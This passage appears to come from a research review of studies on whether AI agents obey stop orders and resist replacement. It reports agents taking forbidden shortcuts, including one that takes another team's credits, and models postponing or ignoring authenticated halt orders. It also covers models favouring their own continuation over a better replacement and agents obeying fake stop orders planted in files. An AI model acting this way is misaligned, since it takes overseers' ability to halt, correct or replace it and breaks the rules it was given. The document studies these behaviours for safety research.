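| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Describing success as critical changed the rate by 0.0 percentage points, and adding existential framing lowered it by 0.5 points. Blocking the official route raised it by 15.7 points.

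This doesn't show that stakes are irrelevant, because the agents completed 98.9% of tasks when the official route was open and so hardly needed the shortcut. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing by the official route, the shortcut always works, and the agent subtracts 20 points for breaking a rule. If success is worth 100 points, the shortcut raises its expected score by 1 point before the penalty. If success is worth 1,000 points, the shortcut adds 10, which is still less than the penalty. If the official route is blocked, the shortcut adds the full 100 points even at the lower stakes. The researchers never combined critical stakes with a blocked route, where higher stakes would be most likely to change an agent's choice.

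With 210 runs per version, the test could also easily have missed an increase of two percentage points, which would have doubled the starting rate. And calling a task critical may not change how much better success is than failure under the agent's goal, which is the difference the stakes claim is about.

Two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. In one blocked run of the cloud-credit task, GLM-5.1 tried the official steps, found itself 500 credits short and took them from the other team. GPT-5.5 reached the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the effect of blocking the route depends on how they blocked it, because the blocked versions also gave the agent a way around the block.

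### Refused at the start or halted partway through

If progress gives agents a reason to continue, they should give up a task more readily before they start than halfway through. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested agents at both points. In the first test, an agent connected to a server to check the server's free disk space and saw a notice that prohibited AI agents and asked them to disconnect. Four models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials.

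In the second test, the agent was running a four-part health check on a server. After its first or second command, it received a message to stop immediately and return control to its operator. Two OpenAI models did not stop in any of 40 trials, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the message after its second command, usually stopped.

| Model | Withdrew when refused at the start | Stopped when halted partway through |
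|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The OpenAI models' results seem to strongly support the progress claim, but Gemini's suggest the opposite. The two tests also differ in much more than progress. They used different tasks, and a notice that prohibits access suggests that the agent is trespassing, whereas a message to stop a routine check doesn't. Munirathinam combined the results for halts after one command and after two, and reported no difference between them. Even if there were one, it would reflect only a single extra command, which is very little progress.

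The OpenAI models may not have been defying the order either. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, all harmless requests for information, and then wrote their summaries. They never mentioned the order when it appeared in a command's output. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials but still finished the task. Munirathinam distinguishes an agent that finishes two small steps and then reports the halt from one that refuses to stop, although both break the rule.

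These models are old, but newer ones can also fail to stop. In a separate simulated task, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 trials, while five other models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in only 8 of their 100 combined trials. Munirathinam then added a program that ended the run as soon as the halt message appeared, and it worked in all 120 trials. With such a program in place, an agent in this set-up gains nothing by ignoring the message, regardless of how much progress it has made or how high the stakes are.

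### The same order at different points in a task

The best available test of progress gives models the same orders at different points in a task. Biyani and colleagues take a record of an agent's work, cut it off partway through, insert an order to stop and see how a model responds. They used six wordings of the order, ten cut-off points and 50 records from each of three sources:

- SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software
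- Terminal-Bench 2, a set of jobs that an agent carries out by typing commands
- SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents

The study planned 63,000 trials across seven recent models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order to stop was genuine. A response counted as non-compliant if the model postponed the order, rejected it or proposed more work on the task.

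Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% in the developers' sessions in SWE-chat and 3.6% on the command-line jobs in Terminal-Bench 2. Three models accounted for most of these cases, and the table compares their responses to early and late orders. In SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, early orders came in the first tenth of the record and late orders in the last tenth. In SWE-chat, early orders came between 10% and 26% of the way through the record, and late orders between 74% and 90%.

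| Model | SWE-bench, early | SWE-bench, late | Terminal-Bench, early | Terminal-Bench, late | SWE-chat, early | SWE-chat, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.0% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 1.4% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 21.6% | 2.9% | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| All seven models | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted late stop orders more often than earlier ones in all three sources, as the progress claim predicts. Kimi K3 did so in two, and Qwen 3.8 27B mostly did the opposite. As orders came later, the average resistance rate for all seven models rose on SWE-bench Verified and stayed roughly flat on SWE-chat. On Terminal-Bench 2, it peaked at 4.5% just past the middle and then fell.

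Much of the early disobedience on Terminal-Bench 2 was unrelated to the task. Qwen often dismissed early orders as suspicious, usually without checking the signature, and did so less often later. If we leave out responses that called the order suspicious, the seven models' average disobedience rate is about 1.1% in the first tenth of the task, 3.5% just past the middle and 1.6% in the last tenth. So disobedience for other reasons rises during the first half of these tasks, then falls as they near completion.

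The models' explanations provide limited support for an effect of progress. On SWE-bench Verified, some models said that their work was nearly finished, but only after the first 40% of a record. Such responses made up 14% of all non-compliance on that benchmark. In one, Kimi confirmed that an order was genuine but postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Stopping would have put that progress at risk, but an agent that could submit its work as it shut down would not have this reason to delay. However, about four-fifths of the increase in non-compliance between the first and last tenths of a record came from responses that gave no reason for continuing.

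Cut-off points also measure progress only roughly. Biyani and colleagues place them by counting messages, so a point 80% of the way through a record could come just before a breakthrough or long after the work was finished. Later orders follow a longer record, which can affect a model's choices even if the model gives no weight to past work. On SWE-chat, later orders also looked less like tests. Two other models judged whether each exchange was an evaluation, and their average score fell from 0.85 for early orders to 0.74 for late ones. A model that behaves better when an exchange looks like a test might therefore disobey more often later, regardless of its progress.

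The reason given for stopping also mattered, and models complied most reliably when told that the task had been cancelled. On Terminal-Bench 2, 1.1% of responses to this order were non-compliant, compared with 6.4% for an automatic scheduled shutdown. Of the non-compliant responses, 48% of those to the scheduled shutdown said that the task came first, compared with 5% of those to the cancellation. This supports the earlier suggestion that models may pursue the result only because someone else wants it. But the two orders were also presented as coming from different sources, so they differed in more than whether finishing the task still had value.

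### When the user changes the task

An agent may also continue with old work because it has failed to incorporate a new instruction. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Users Change Their Mind* using InterruptBench, a set of web tasks in which the user adds, corrects or withdraws a requirement partway through. In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. The agent in one run acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the search form, so its answer was wrong.

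Zou and colleagues introduced the change after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the original run. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47% of the tasks when the change came at 20% and 57% when it came at 80%. Between the same two points, the completion rate fell from 47% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 32% to 28% for the open model Qwen3-235B. They conclude that larger models make good use of their earlier work, while smaller ones get stuck on outdated assumptions.

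Identical results across models weaken their evidence for smaller models. The largest reported decline is for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 44% to 24%, but its results at the three later points are identical to DeepSeek-V3.1's on every website, so at least one set is probably a copying error. Mistral Large 3's results at the 80% point also match Qwen's exactly.

InterruptBench measures whether agents can change course, not whether they are willing to stop. But the trouble agents have with new instructions could also make them carry on after an order to stop, even if they have no incentive to resist.

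### Unclear instructions or a reason to continue?

In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind argued that unclear priorities could explain apparent shutdown resistance. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down before it could submit its answers. With no guidance on how to respond, it asked for the next problem straight away in only 7% of 1,000 runs. This measure was strict, since pausing to save its answers also counted as disobedience.

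When the team warned Gemini that a shutdown might come and told it to comply, compliance rose to 84%. When they also told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, compliance reached 100%. Compliance stayed at 100% when they told the model it would be wiped and replaced, so raising the stakes for the model itself had no visible effect. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run with these clearer instructions.

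In another test, the team returned to the original instructions but sent the shutdown order after the models had submitted their answers. All three models complied every time. The team concluded that the earlier behavior came from attempts to finish the task and ambiguity about which instruction took priority, so a survival drive wasn't needed to explain it. Gemini's reasoning also suggested that it often treated the shutdown notice as a possible part of the puzzle.

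Critics replied that this is still instrumental behaviour, because the model avoided shutdown to complete its task, and the original argument about chess robots requires nothing more. In terms of the decision rule (*g* − *f*) × *L* > *C*, clearer instructions may have raised *C*, the downside of disobeying, without changing *L*, the loss from being stopped. The model would then still have a reason to continue, and could act on it in a situation that the instructions didn't cover.

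Defenders of the analysis accept that a model can resist being stopped in order to finish an assigned task, but they worry more about goals it acquires in training and carries between conversations. If an agent's only goals come from its instructions, developers can tell it that stopping takes priority. The critics doubt that developers can anticipate every harmful way to complete a task, and expect training on longer tasks to strengthen instrumental reasoning.

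Later results support parts of both positions. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues allowed the shortcut, agents took it in 17 of 210 runs if it helped with the task but in only one if it didn't. The rules were the same in both versions, so the agents were responding to how useful the shortcut was.

In a follow-up on three of the blocked tasks, two Gemini models took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report problems instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4 of 18. A more specific rule had the same effect, as did an approved way to report a problem and have the task count as complete. In some runs, the models mentioned the rule and then broke it.

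In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), agents have to stop an analysis themselves when a necessary earlier step has failed. Telling GPT-6 Astra that a justified stop counted as completing the task raised its rate of correct stops from 23% to 79%, but lowered its rate of correct decisions to proceed from 82% to 67%. Twelve of the 13 agents still stopped correctly less than half the time. No supervisor ordered these agents to stop, so the results concern their judgement rather than their obedience, but they show that giving agents permission to stop doesn't always get them to stop when they should.

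Agents can also be unsure whether a stop order is genuine. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Claude Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's from 12% to 48%. Some of this caution may be useful. The researchers also hid fake stop orders in files the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeyed genuine orders, obeyed 26 of 32 fake ones, while Fable 5 obeyed only one.

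But doubts about authority can't explain every case. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model received confirmation that the order was genuine. Some of these models still misunderstood what to do. About 18% of the non-compliant responses with a recorded reason accepted the order but used the command for postponing it. Models sometimes read a warning about their computing budget as a deadline. Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", although the message told it to stop immediately.

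### A model that judges its own replacement

Some researchers test for a preference for staying in use even when no task is under way. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, showed 23 models benchmark scores for an AI system already in use and for a slightly better replacement. Each model chose between the two systems twice in each of 1,000 such scenarios, once playing the current system and once playing the replacement.

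A model's self-preservation rate is how often it chose whichever system it was playing, keeping the current system in one role and switching to the replacement in the other. A model that considered only the scores would make the same choice in both roles. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, and 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Models often objected to the cost of switching when playing the current system but dismissed the same cost when playing the replacement.

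One result fits Bostrom's point that an agent has less reason to survive if a successor will pursue the same goal. Telling Qwen3-30B that the new model was a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered its rate from 77% to 68%. The rate fell from 33% to 17% in the version trained to reason at length, but that model's original result varied widely between runs.

Higher stakes had mixed effects. The self-preservation rate fell as the replacement's performance advantage grew. Migliarini and colleagues also tested scenarios in which the current system was more likely to produce malicious or vulnerable code. In these, the rate was higher than in the ordinary scenarios for three of the six models and lower for the other three.

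The role may explain much of the bias. A model playing a product that competes for a job may argue for that product because the role implies that the user expects it to. Telling the standard Qwen3-30B to put the company's interests first lowered its rate from 77% to 48%, and telling it to accept replacement lowered it to 32%. A low rate can also reflect poor judgement. In a separate test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with worse scores. The models in these tests only made recommendations, so the tests didn't measure whether they would act to prevent their replacement.

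### What the tests have yet to isolate

No test found for this report isolates the effect of an agent's horizon or patience. Researchers would have to give the same order to copies of an agent that differed only in how far ahead they looked or how much weight they gave to later rewards. The existing tests are also short. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues limited each run to 30 minutes of working time, and Biyani and colleagues recorded only one or two responses to each order in most of their tests.

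The tests do not separate the effect of progress from the effects of the record's length, the work left to do and the amount of unsaved work. None of them varies how much the agent has already done while holding the remaining work constant. None compares an order that preserves the agent's files with one that destroys them, or agents guaranteed a restart with agents told that the same task is over for good. In one order, Biyani and colleagues told agents that an urgent incident was taking priority over the task, which could suggest a pause, but they did not promise that the task would resume. On Terminal-Bench 2, most models that disobeyed this order expressed doubt that it was genuine.

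Researchers have tried to vary the stakes by changing how they describe a task's importance, but they have not established that this makes the agent value success more. They could first measure this by asking the agent to choose between completing the task and some other reward. They could then vary the stakes in a situation where obeying an order would definitely prevent success.

A test of whether progress affects resistance to stopping would also need to check how much of the task the agent believes it has done. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) reports that some agents correctly identify the stage of a task before they begin but later often name a stage they have already passed. Others declare a task complete before they have met its goal. An agent that is 90% finished but thinks it is halfway through might respond to being stopped like one that is halfway through.

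These comparisons will require many trials because the newest models seldom disobey. If a model resists 1% of early orders to stop and 2% of late ones, researchers need about 2,300 trials of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is practical when each trial is a single response to a recorded task, but much harder when an agent has to work for several days in each trial.
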